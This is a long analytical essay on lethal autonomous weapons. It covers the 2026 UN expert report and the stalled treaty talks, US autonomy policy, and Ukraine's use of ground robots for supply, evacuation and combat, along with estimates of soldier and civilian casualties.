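The cause is disputed. The press at first suspected a computer fault, but a military inquiry blamed a mechanical one, and the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, announced in early 2008 that a pin had sheared. By some accounts, the crew was aiming the gun by hand at the time. If the inquiry was right, "robotic cannon" is a misleading name, and we can learn almost nothing from the accident about letting computers choose targets. It would then be a breakdown like the burst hydraulic hose, and so deadly because the machine was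 a gun.

The limits failed because they governed where the shells were supposed to go but didn't stop the barrels from pointing at the other crews. Those soldiers had to be there to work the guns, much as somebody has to enter a factory robot's cell to unjam it. Nobody could have deactivated the gun in time, because it nominally fires about 1,100 rounds a minute, or 18 a second. A steel block that kept the barrels from turning towards people would have been a better safeguard, provided that it didn't break as well, because it works without anyone having to react.

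### What states adopted in September

The experts adopted their final report by consensus. The official date of adoption was 4 September 2026, but the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had suggested stopping the clock that evening, and the meeting finished in the early hours of the next day. The report has no legal force.

The text contains an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which states had failed to produce for years. It covers any combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results without intervention by a human operator. The description depends on what the system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained before the adoption how the text treats targets that people have already chosen. If personnel pick out a particular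 enemy formation, that is a "specific group of targets". If they name only a class, such as tanks, and the system decides which tanks to attack, it still counts as autonomous. Restricting a weapon to one type of target therefore does not by itself take it outside the description.

In the December draft, the weapon and its other components had to be "functionally integrated". The adopted version requires only that they operate together. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this could cover loose networks, where one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and any of several weapons attacks it. The components of such a system may not be known in advance. This would complicate limits on time and place. A network may have dozens of search areas and time limits, so an army could respect every drone's limits while the network as a whole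 hunted targets across a province for a month.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states removed the text's references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed its scope from international law in general to international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text.

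Losing the word "predictability" matters less than losing explainability and traceability. Presenting the report a week later, in den Bosch said that its safeguards are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances, which is close to what the ICRC means by predictability in the broad sense. Investigators need explainability and traceability after a strike to find out why a weapon attacked what it did.

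The chair had already dropped a paragraph that, in the December draft, said states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that no one could use lawfully, with an exception for training and countermeasures. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the meeting on 3 September, records him explaining that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. He left the paragraph for later negotiations because replacing "shall" with "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted its removal.

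The limit on self-modification seems to have disappeared very late. On 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging states to keep provisions that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters and that the weapon can be deactivated. The same day, Turkey stated for the record that paragraph 36D did not rule out autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person had authorised. But a week later, France listed limits on a system changing its own mission parameters among the elements missing from the report. France's statement is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting.

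It is less clear what happened to the limits on duration, area and number of engagements. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report specifies how people exercise control and judgement, and includes "relevant measures". Italy also said the report had measures to put those concepts into practice. Panama complained that it lacked, among other things, practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. States may not have agreed to the December wording.

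### Why there is no treaty

The report went to the CCW's Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states start negotiating a binding agreement. In Human Rights Watch (2026), three campaign groups asked for a mandate to complete such an agreement within a year. States instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, WFTV reported, but did not commit to making it binding.

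By September, 70 of the CCW's 128 parties had backed negotiations, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement, and the United States, Russia and Israel all opposed the plan.

Russia argued at the preparatory meeting that existing law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that nobody had given a convincing argument for extra restrictions. It accepted that human control is important but said that each state should decide what form it takes. It also claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce humanitarian harm.

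The United States put more weight on the technical difficulties. It told the same meeting that experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review a modified weapon. It wanted several more years of work, with more sessions each year. On 3 September, it had pointed out that states belong to different treaties and so have to be careful about what a text presents as settled law. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that both the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that Washington wanted flexibility over human judgement.

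Austria thinks more discussion won't settle the remaining issues. It told the preparatory meeting that the technology is moving too fast for further delay, and that differing national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law. It believes that humans must always remain in control and that a protocol should distinguish acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

The ICRC wants states to negotiate a treaty in 2027 that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to target people and limits the others to targets that are military objectives by nature. It also wants unpredictable autonomous weapons banned, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026). It seeks these rules to protect people caught up in war and to help armies obey the law. Stricter rules for weapons that target people make sense, because a fighter's legal status can change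 much faster than a tank's.

The main disagreement is over whether specific limits add anything to the general law. Russia is right that the general law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. But it doesn't specify whether a drone may search for targets across 100 square kilometres for a day, and under national guidelines each army would decide that for itself. If two armies with the same drone set very different limits, it would be hard to show that either had broken the law until civilians had been killed. A treaty could settle some of these questions in advance.

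The American worry about detail is also reasonable, because a single time limit for all missions would make little sense. Half an hour may be far too long over a market and needlessly short over the open sea. A treaty could instead require commanders to set and record a limit for each mission. Investigators could then at least compare what a weapon did with what its commander had authorised.

### What American policy requires

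The United States already has a rule of this kind for its own forces. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that fit commanders' and operators' intentions. A weapon that can't do this must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator. So the dispute in Geneva is not really about whether such limits are useful.

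The directive, however, sets no numerical limits on area or duration. A commander who intends to search 100 square kilometres for 24 hours complies as fully as one who intends to search 4 square kilometres for half an hour. The directive protects people only from weapons that stray from the commander's plan, so a bad plan can still comply with it.

The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces field them. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases or ships from attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle, as long as those systems don't target people. The exemption makes sense for a gun like the Phalanx on a ship at sea, but the Patriot shows that a defensive system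 can still be very dangerous to friendly aircraft.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, points towards more autonomy. As NDTV reported, it warns that the speed of future warfare and the progress of America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". It also adds material on reducing harm to civilians. It says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them.

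Some targeting experts hope more automation will make strikes safer, for example by checking a proposed target against Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. Such a check would be a useful addition to a limit on area because it might flag a school inside the boundary, but it would miss anything not on the map, such as a hospital set up in an outpost the day before.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. It could have done so without an announcement, since it approved the April doctrine without telling the public, and outsiders learned of those changes only after Bloomberg obtained the document.

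Meanwhile the Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. But Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) explains that the command is still a concept, and that Hegseth's memorandum only orders officials to establish a pathway to it by October 2027.

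Using more weapons exposes more vehicles to wrong attacks, even if every mission is short. If 1,200 drones each fly the half-hour mission over 4 square kilometres, together they expose as many newly arriving vehicles as the single day-long mission and cause the same average of 4.8 wrong attacks. A rule like the 2023 directive, which limits each weapon separately, does not cap that total.

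## Sending robots to fight so that soldiers do not die

Armies have a strong reason to put robots on the battlefield, whatever diplomats decide about their weapons. A robot can go where a soldier would probably die, and if it doesn't come back, nobody has to write to its parents. The argument has four steps:

1. Commanders owe their soldiers protection from needless risk.
2. A robot can do some combat tasks as well as a soldier can.
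3. Sending the robot removes the risk to the soldier.
4. Commanders should therefore send the robot, unless something weightier forbids it.

### When a risk is needless

The philosopher Bradley Strawser, who later taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, defended the first step in *Moral predators* (2010), an article about uncrewed aircraft. His "principle of unnecessary risk" applies when one person orders another to achieve a good goal. Other things being equal, the person giving the order must not expose the other to a potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that nothing safer can. The means must also not be unjust or make the world worse.

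Suppose a drone and a piloted plane could both destroy a bridge that an invading army is about to cross. If the drone is as likely to hit the bridge and no more likely to hit anyone else, the commander should send the drone, because the pilot would be risking death for nothing. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser as saying that drones continue a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe".

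The principle is hard to deny, but it applies only when other things are equal. It does not support using a robot that is worse at the job or more dangerous to civilians, and it would not support using robots at all if they made governments much readier to go to war.

The soldiers' cause also has to be just. *The Moral Case for Drones* (2012) summarises Strawser's duty as one owed to people fighting on the "just" side, and The Brooklyn Rail (2016) similarly argued that an obligation to remove soldiers from danger seems less compelling if they are following orders to achieve an unjust objective. Russia and Ukraine both send ground robots to the front, but Strawser's argument can apply to at most one of them. A general who leads an unjust invasion still has some duty to his soldiers, but the obvious way to protect them is to withdraw them from the war.

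Finally, a critic can accept the principle but deny that a particular drone campaign satisfies it. *Moral Predators*, a blog post that borrows Strawser's title, argues that strikes outside judicial oversight do not meet "the demands of justice", as Strawser requires. This objection concerns how governments choose their targets, and it would apply equally to strikes from piloted planes.

### Why the argument supports remote control first

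A soldier who steers a robot from a cellar many kilometres away is already safe from an ambush, so letting the robot decide when to shoot doesn't make him much safer.

Suppose that carrying ammunition to a forward position on foot kills the soldier on 1 trip in 100, and that delivering it by remote-controlled robot kills the operator on 1 trip in 10,000, because the enemy sometimes finds the cellar where the operator works. Remote control then removes 99% of the risk, so full autonomy can remove at most the remaining 1%.

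Autonomy matters more when the radio link is unreliable. If the link fails on 1 trip in 5 and a soldier has to walk instead, the average risk per trip is

0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0021,

or about 1 death in 480 trips. Remote operation then removes only 79% of the original risk, and a robot that could drive itself whenever the link failed would bring this back to about 99%. But that robot needs only to drive by itself, and a supply robot doesn't have to fire at anything.

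Ukrainian soldiers have tried this kind of autonomy. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reports that a robot drove nearly 20 kilometres along a set route without an operator intervening. The soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to make a three-dimensional model, much as Waymo maps streets. They say the system lets operators spend less effort on steering and more on watching for mines and drone ambushes, and that it can keep the robot useful if communications fail.

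The harder case is a robot with a machine gun that loses its link to its operator while defending a trench. Its commander can let the robot choose its own targets or let the gun fall silent, in which case soldiers behind the trench may die. The duty to protect those soldiers counts in favour of autonomous fire, but it isn't decisive, because letting the robot choose targets may shift risk from them to anyone it mistakes for an enemy.

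In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) think that the crucial question about an autonomous weapon is whether it redistributes risk fairly, and that some "killer robots" will pass this test. Most earlier defenders of such weapons instead added up the lives saved and lost. Simpson and Müller's question seems the right one, but answering it requires knowing how often the weapon picks the wrong target, whereas the case for remote operation requires knowing only that the operator is away from the fighting.

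### What the Pentagon wants robots for

Wallach and Allen wrote in 2008 that military planners hoped robot soldiers would reduce human deaths. The Korea Times (2026) quoted Pete Hegseth giving different reasons when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. He said the pace of war was changing faster than the process supporting it, cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread low-cost precision strikes, and the military needed "both quality and quantity".

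*Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) likewise describes the command as an answer to a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that a four-star officer would lead the command, which would sit alongside the 11 existing combatant commands, and that each armed service would set up its own component. The Pentagon still needs Congress to approve it, according to *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* (Weeks, 2026).

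The Pentagon can care about soldiers' lives as well as cost, but saving money and saving soldiers are separate reasons to use robots, and they can lead to different choices of machine. A cheap attack drone that replaces an expensive missile may not save any soldiers, because the missile had no crew. The Ukrainian army is short of soldiers, so it has a more direct need to keep them alive, and it has used ground robots so widely that its experience is the best available test of whether robots save soldiers.

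### Ukraine's supply robots

Drones have made it extremely dangerous for people or vehicles to move near the Ukrainian front. By one account, the zone where they are likely to be attacked extends 20 to 25 kilometres from the line of contact. Ground robots now carry many of the supplies that have to cross it.

Ukraine's Defence Ministry counts their missions using Delta, the army's battlefield information system. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) gives its monthly figures for logistics and evacuation, from which the daily averages follow:

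| Month in 2026 | Missions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| February | 7,960 | 284 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| April | 11,028 | 368 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| June | 16,664 | 555 |
| July | 19,940 | 643 |
| August | 25,143 | 811 |

Ukraine's ground drones completed 31,398 missions in October, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). That is more than four times the January figure and about one mission every 85 seconds. KATC (2026) reported that 167 units had fully integrated the robots into their operations, so their use isn't confined to a few elite units.

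Most of these machines resemble motorised trolleys and mostly haul loads. Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the army's heaviest users of robots, about 95% of tasks involve logistics or evacuation and only 2% involve combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in the same month a year later. In an interview for *UGVs Are Basically Glovo at War* (Koval, 2026), Viktor Pavlov, an officer in the brigade's robot battalion, compared the operation to Glovo, a food delivery company. Soldiers place orders, and software processes and schedules them.

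Pavlov also said that the ultimate goal is to replace people in "high-risk roles". He means roles that are dangerous for the person doing them, which don't necessarily put others at risk. A trolley carrying water across an empty field, for example, is unlikely to hurt a bystander. Most of these missions don't need an armed robot either. Much of the cargo is ammunition, so the missions are still part of the fighting, but they fit the two restrictions much better than the phrase "robot army" suggests.

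### Robots that attack and defend

Combat missions are a small share of the total, but they test the more controversial part of the argument. Ukrainian officers said that one robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) quotes Mykola Zinkevych of the Third Army Corps, who said that "Robots do not bleed" and that only the robot was present.

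The robot was remotely controlled, and it needed maintenance and more ammunition every 48 hours, or about 22 times in 45 days. If mechanics went forward each time, they took some of the risk that the robot was supposed to remove. If the robot drove back instead, it left the position empty. The claim also comes from the unit itself, and we can't conclude much from the position's survival without knowing how often the Russians attacked it.

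In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried a robot to Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held land on the Black Sea. The robot rolled ashore and opened fire with a machine gun. Ukrainian commandos had done a similar job at considerable risk when they raided the spit in August 2024. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, says that the outcome of the robot's raid remains unclear, so we can't tell whether it did the job as well as the commandos did.

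Noone describes a clearer success north of Dobropillya, in eastern Ukraine. Five Russian soldiers had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied small buildings. Operators killed them using three aerial drones and two ground robots armed with heavy machine guns, and no Ukrainian infantry took part. The Lowy Institute also reported that three Russian soldiers surrendered to a robot near Lyman in January 2026.

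People still decide when these robots fire. The deputy commander of a Ukrainian tank battalion, who uses the call sign Afghan, told the BBC that robots can move, observe and detect an enemy by themselves, but a human operator decides whether to open fire. According to the Croatian site tportal, he cited ethics and international humanitarian law, because a robot might identify the wrong target or attack a civilian. One officer can't speak for every unit, and the gun on the Kinburn robot had an AI-assisted targeting system that may influence what its operator chooses to shoot. Still, most of the evidence concerns remotely operated weapons, and very little of it shows what would happen if ground robots chose their own targets.

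This arrangement depends heavily on communications. Many operators use Starlink satellite terminals, which are harder to jam than ordinary radio. Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that Russia is working with China on ways to block the service. He expects Ukraine to work hard on full autonomy in response, though many robots still can't navigate the churned-up ground on their own. If jamming improves faster than autonomous driving, soldiers may have to take back some supply runs. If autonomous firing is easier to build than autonomous driving, commanders may unfortunately want stationary guns that choose their own targets before they want robots that drive themselves.

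### Getting the wounded out

The strongest case for using robots is evacuation, because a failed rescue can kill the rescuers as well as the wounded soldier. Soldiers carrying a comrade move slowly, and a drone pilot who finds them can hit several people at once.

Bidochko describes a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed six robots sent to rescue him before a seventh brought him back alive on a 64-kilometre mission. Losing six robots to save one man seems well worth it, but a commander who lost six rescue teams this way would have made a terrible decision.

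This suggests a way to improve the second step of the argument. A robot doesn't have to be as good as a soldier on each attempt, because a commander can keep sending robots after the first few fail. If each robot had a 1 in 7 chance of getting through, seven robots would have a 66% chance of at least one success (1 − (6/7)⁷), but nobody could decently ask seven teams of people to each accept a 1 in 7 chance.

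The robots in the rescue more likely saved one life, the trapped soldier's, than six teams. Without them, a commander would probably have stopped trying after losing one or two teams, or sent none, and the army might have given up on the soldier.

Robots are also poor at evacuating wounded soldiers. LB.ua's *Вивезти пораненого з кілзони* (2026) quotes a soldier, Ihor Lutsenko, who says that they usually average no more than 7 to 10 kilometres an hour and that drones and mines often destroy them on the way to the casualty or back. In March 2026, a robot near Pokrovsk travelled about 12 kilometres each way to fetch a wounded soldier and took 12 hours, an average of 2 kilometres an hour. A drone hit the robot, and its connection dropped for a while, but the soldier survived.

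Better vehicles involve trade-offs. The Maul, a closed capsule on wheels, can reach 60 kilometres an hour and protects its passenger from shrapnel, but he may struggle to climb out in an emergency. The Termit is open and reaches about 15 kilometres an hour. Its passenger can escape more easily, but has only a ballistic blanket for cover. Neither carries a medic, so a soldier with a tourniquet high on his leg may lose the leg if he spends hours on the robot. Medics in an armoured vehicle could loosen or move the tourniquet on the way.

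Reports disagree sharply about how common these evacuations are. The 3rd Assault Brigade says that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. But Ihor Plis, a colonel in the Medical Forces, said robots carried out 0.25% to 0.3% of all medical evacuations at the front, according to Glavcom's *Яку частку медичних евакуацій на фронті забезпечують роботи* (2026). The brigade is far better equipped than most, which probably explains much of the difference. The Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine’s drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive* (2026) found that many units had not yet received any evacuation robots.

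Going by Plis's figure, almost all the missions in the Ministry's "logistics and evacuation" total are probably logistics, though the few rescues get most of the attention. Some missions are both, since a robot often carries ammunition and water forward and picks up a wounded soldier on the way back. The soldier may have to wait several days for a robot to come.

### From missions to lives

A mission count measures how much an army uses its robots. To turn it into an estimate of casualties, we need to know what would have happened without them:

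casualties avoided = missions × soldier trips replaced per mission × chance that a trip kills or wounds the soldier.

If each of October's 31,398 missions replaced 2 soldier trips, and 1 trip in 1,000 would have killed or wounded the soldier, the robots prevented about 63 casualties that month. If each mission instead replaced 10 trips, which is plausible for a robot carrying 250 kilograms, and 1 trip in 100 would have caused a casualty, they prevented about 3,140. Neither set of assumptions is absurd, but the second estimate is 50 times the first.

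The true number of trips replaced could also be zero for some missions. Heavy aerial drones deliver almost all the food, ammunition and water to some of the most forward positions, so a ground robot may only be replacing a drone. In other cases nobody would have made the trip, and the soldiers at the front would have gone without supplies. The robot's cargo may still save their lives, but the formula doesn't count lives saved that way.

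*112,000 missions since start of year* (2026) quotes the Defence Ministry's fairly careful statement that each mission has "the potential" to save soldiers' lives and health. But a government at war has reasons to advertise its successes, and the units that log missions have reasons too, because they earn points for each successful one and can spend them on equipment. This is a sensible way to distribute robots to units that use them, but it also rewards a unit for making two small deliveries where one large one would do. Failed missions earn nothing, so we can learn little from a count of successes about how many robots the army loses.

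Ukrainian figures for Russian losses show how loose such counts can be. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the General Staff's separate tally for the whole war since 2022 was only 3,213 on 23 November. The counts may measure different things, since a robot can survive a hit, but either one alone would mislead a reader. Ukraine also claims that these losses have forced Russia to put soldiers and armoured vehicles back on supply runs. If true, this is modest evidence that supply robots keep people out of danger.

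Loss rates also vary widely. An officer in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his company had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one through operator error. At that rate, the chance of losing six robots in a row would be (1/30)⁶, or about 1 in 729 million. The trapped soldier's rescuers clearly faced a much deadlier route, so averages from one sector are nearly useless for predicting losses in another.

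The NC13 unit of the 3rd Assault Brigade, which sends robots loaded with explosives into Russian positions, has tried to estimate directly how many lives they save. According to CNN Portugal's *Os robôs estão a redefinir a guerra na Ucrânia* (2026), the unit calculated that its 164 robot assaults would have required 2,300 soldiers without the robots, about 14 per assault. It expected half of those soldiers to be killed or wounded, so it credits the robots with saving about 1,000 Ukrainians.

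The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that half the soldiers would be lost. The unit's commanders have fought in infantry battles and may be good judges of an assault's likely losses, but if a tenth had been lost instead, the estimate would fall to 230. It also includes the wounded, who usually outnumber the dead. The biggest problem is the comparison, because an army with too few infantry would hardly have launched 164 assaults in which it expected to lose half the attackers. Without robots, it might have launched 20, or used artillery.

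No published casualty estimate seems to have a comparison group. The closest is a figure from the Ukrainian journalist Yuriy Butusov, in New Lines Magazine, that average monthly casualties had fallen by about half since the army created the 3rd Army Corps. The corps, which grew out of the 3rd Assault Brigade, has robots, but Butusov gives much of the credit to better command and coordination. His figure also compares the corps with its own past, when the fighting may have been heavier or lighter.

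In principle, the army could make a proper comparison. Because robots are scarce, it could choose at random which of several similar units receives the next batch, then compare how many people each unit loses on supply runs per ton delivered. Commanders would understandably object, because they want to send robots to the most dangerous routes first. That policy makes ordinary comparisons misleading, since units with more robots may have more casualties simply because their routes are more dangerous. Armies also keep casualty figures secret during a war, so a good study may have to wait until the war ends.

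When a drone destroys a robotic trolley on a road where a soldier would otherwise have been walking, the robot has very probably saved somebody, so the central claim is credible even without a comparison group. But nobody knows how large the benefit is, and its size matters when weighing it against harms.

### Why officers still want infantry

The Third Army Corps wants robots to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026, Mint (2026) reported. This target applies only to the corps, not to the whole army. The corps's commander, Andrii Biletskyi, said that infantry now does only about 10% of the tasks it did before drones became widespread. He has also suggested that robots could eventually reduce the need for front-line infantry by up to 80%.

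Even if the corps meets its target, casualties may not fall by a third just because there are a third fewer soldiers at the front. Robots may take over the safest third of the work or the most dangerous third. A soldier relieved of a supply run might also move to another dangerous post, since an army short of people has many to fill. Pavlov hopes the soldiers replaced by robots will move to safer positions, but his commanders will decide where they go.

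Most officers who praise the robots don't expect them to replace infantry altogether. Oleksandr Afanasiev, who commands the ground-robot unit of Ukraine's K2 brigade, said that infantry "cannot be replaced" but needs support from robots. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, a former commander-in-chief, says that robots can already take some soldiers off the front line, but that current technology can't replace people at scale.

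Part of the reason is that infantry fights in trenches, rubble and buildings, which slow robots or stop them. Kirichenko argued in January 2026 that soldiers are still needed to clear and hold ground when small groups of Russians push into a town. The operation at Dobropillya shows that robots can do some of the clearing, but it is less clear that they could have searched every room or looked after any civilians they found inside.

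Robots have similar limits in evacuation. RBC-Ukraine's *НРК стають жертвами дронів, потрібна броня* (2026) reports a Ukrainian servicewoman's view that robots can't fully replace fast armoured transport for the wounded. A robot may carry a casualty through the most dangerous few kilometres, but he then needs people who can treat him.

There are also too few robots. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, set a goal of producing at least 50,000 ground robots in a year, but a representative of one manufacturer told the CEPA think tank that replacing most soldiers in front-line positions would take about 150,000 to 200,000 a year. Her company sells robots, so her estimate may be high, but even half of it would exceed the goal. The robots would also need repairs. Pavlov says that every combat unit needs a workshop with mechanics, welders, network engineers and radio technicians, and that nobody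 in Ukraine is systematically training engineers for this work.

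## Whether fewer soldiers' deaths means fewer deaths

An army that replaces soldiers with robots can cut its own losses without reducing the number of people who die. For any war,

total deaths = own soldiers + enemy soldiers + civilians,

and the robots directly reduce only the first term. If 100 fewer soldiers die on one side but 150 more civilians do, the war has become deadlier, although the army can truthfully tell its soldiers' families that the robots worked. Robots could also lead to more battles or more wars, which would raise all three terms.

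### Moving the risk to civilians

The sociologist Martin Shaw thinks Western armies have kept their soldiers safe partly by exposing civilians to more danger. In *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* (2004), he points out that aircrews are safest when they bomb from high altitude, but that bombing from there inevitably leads to targeting errors. Nobody intends any particular error, but planners know that some will happen, so Shaw calls the transfer of risk "deliberate and systematic". He also argues that Western armies pass much of the danger of ground combat to local allies. His rounded estimates for four wars are very lopsided:

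| War | Western soldiers killed by the enemy | Civilians killed directly by Western forces |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 250 | 3,500 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 0 | 500 |
| Afghanistan, 2001–03 | 60 | 1,000–10,000 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 140 | 3,750–9,900 |

These figures show that soldiers and civilians faced very unequal risks, but not that the risk moved from one group to the other. To show a transfer, we would need to know how many civilians would have died if the pilots had flown lower or the infantry had gone in instead. Street fighting with artillery support might well have killed more civilians. Shaw himself says these wars directly killed far fewer civilians than the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

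The ratio of civilian to military deaths can also rise while both civilian and military deaths fall. Suppose an army used to lose 100 soldiers and kill 100 civilians in a campaign, and now loses 1 soldier and kills 50 civilians. The ratio has risen from 1 to 50, but 149 fewer people have died.

*Whose Life Is Worth More?*, a book about how armies rank lives in war, accepts that there is a trade-off between protecting soldiers and sparing enemy civilians. It criticises Shaw for treating the aversion to sacrifice as more fixed than it is, since an army's priorities can change even during a single deployment. If so, risk transfer is a policy that commanders can reverse.

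Robots may make it easier to protect both aircrews and civilians. Pilots fly high to stay alive, but bombing from that height endangers civilians. An uncrewed aircraft has no crew to lose, so it can fly low and look more closely if commanders are willing to risk having it shot down.

A different worry is that an army can undermine its permission to kill enemy soldiers by protecting its own, which it has a duty to do. This paradox comes from Paul Kahn, a Yale law professor whom Tarjáni (2025), in *A kockázatmentes háború paradoxona*, credits with the idea of riskless warfare. Kahn starts from the idea that soldiers are permitted to kill each other because each threatens the other. If one side removes its soldiers from danger, the other side's soldiers no longer threaten them, and the justification for killing those soldiers weakens.

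The paradox seems weaker than it first looks. Soldiers who can't reach a drone's operator may still be shelling a town or attacking his country's infantry, and he can justifiably kill them to protect those people. The paradox also hardly applies to Ukraine, where both armies still have many soldiers in danger. It concerns whether killing is justified, so it doesn't show that more people will die. But it is a useful reminder to count enemy conscripts in the total. Shaw's figures put Iraqi military deaths in 1991 at between 20,000 and 56,000, far more than Western deaths and direct civilian deaths combined.

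### Robots that can afford to wait

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued that robots could be more careful than soldiers because they don't need to protect themselves. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching man is armed may shoot early because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait until the man is close enough to identify, because if he is armed and fires first, the army loses only a machine.

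Suppose that of every 100 cars that fail to stop at a checkpoint, 1 carries a bomb and 99 have confused drivers. Soldiers who fire at every such car will shoot at 99 innocent drivers for each bomber. If the army puts a robot at the barrier and keeps its soldiers well back, it can let all 100 cars reach the barrier and will lose about one robot.

Waiting works only if the robot isn't guarding anyone. A robot in front of an occupied trench has no fear of dying, but the soldiers behind it may die if it lets an attacker get past. Commanders may also be reluctant to risk an expensive machine. And the robot will wait only if somebody has ordered or programmed it to.

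Autonomous robots that fight more humanely than soldiers are still a proposal, and the evidence for them is thin so far. Arkin and his colleagues have demonstrated an "ethical governor", software meant to block a weapon from firing when a strike would break its rules, but only in simulation. No published study seems to have compared how long robots and soldiers hold fire in combat.

The advantage doesn't depend on autonomy, however, because an operator in a distant cellar can also wait safely. Philosophy Talk's *Ethics in War* describes a similar argument from defenders of drones, that remote crews can stay calm and need not act out of fear. If being safe were enough to make people careful, we would expect drone operators to be unusually careful.

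### Short-range drones in Ukraine

United Nations human rights monitors have documented attacks in Ukraine in which drone operators deliberately targeted people who were driving private cars, cycling or walking outdoors. The monitors counted 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*. Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas* reported that Russian attacks in Ukrainian-held territory caused 89% of these casualties.

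The numbers have risen since then:

| Period | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 |
| 2025 | 580 | 3,295 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 369 |
| May 2026 | 64 | 539 |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 |

The annual and March figures come from *Civilian casualties in Ukraine rose by 49% in March compared with February* (2026), and the May figures from UN Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* gives the July figures, which were the highest monthly figures of the full-scale war up to then. July had more than twice as many deaths as the average month in 2025, which had 48.

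In April 2026, a strike involving short-range drones hit a market in Nikopol, killing five civilians and injuring at least 26. Three days later, a strike on a city bus killed four. In a UN Ukraine press release (2026), the head of the UN monitoring mission said many people who had fled the front described feeling "hunted" while shopping for food or walking their dogs.

UN News' *Ukraine* (2026) reported that short-range drones were the leading cause of civilian death and injury in both Ukrainian-controlled and Russian-occupied territory. The UN also reports Russia's claim that 250 civilians died on Russian territory in the first half of 2026, though that figure isn't limited to short-range drones.

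People steer most of these drones by watching live video, so a deliberate attack can meet every condition for monitoring. The operator sees the cyclist, understands what he is seeing, and can steer away until the last second or so, but attacks anyway. Monitoring protects civilians only if someone who can stop the drone also wants to, and a better camera will help an operator who wants to kill a civilian.

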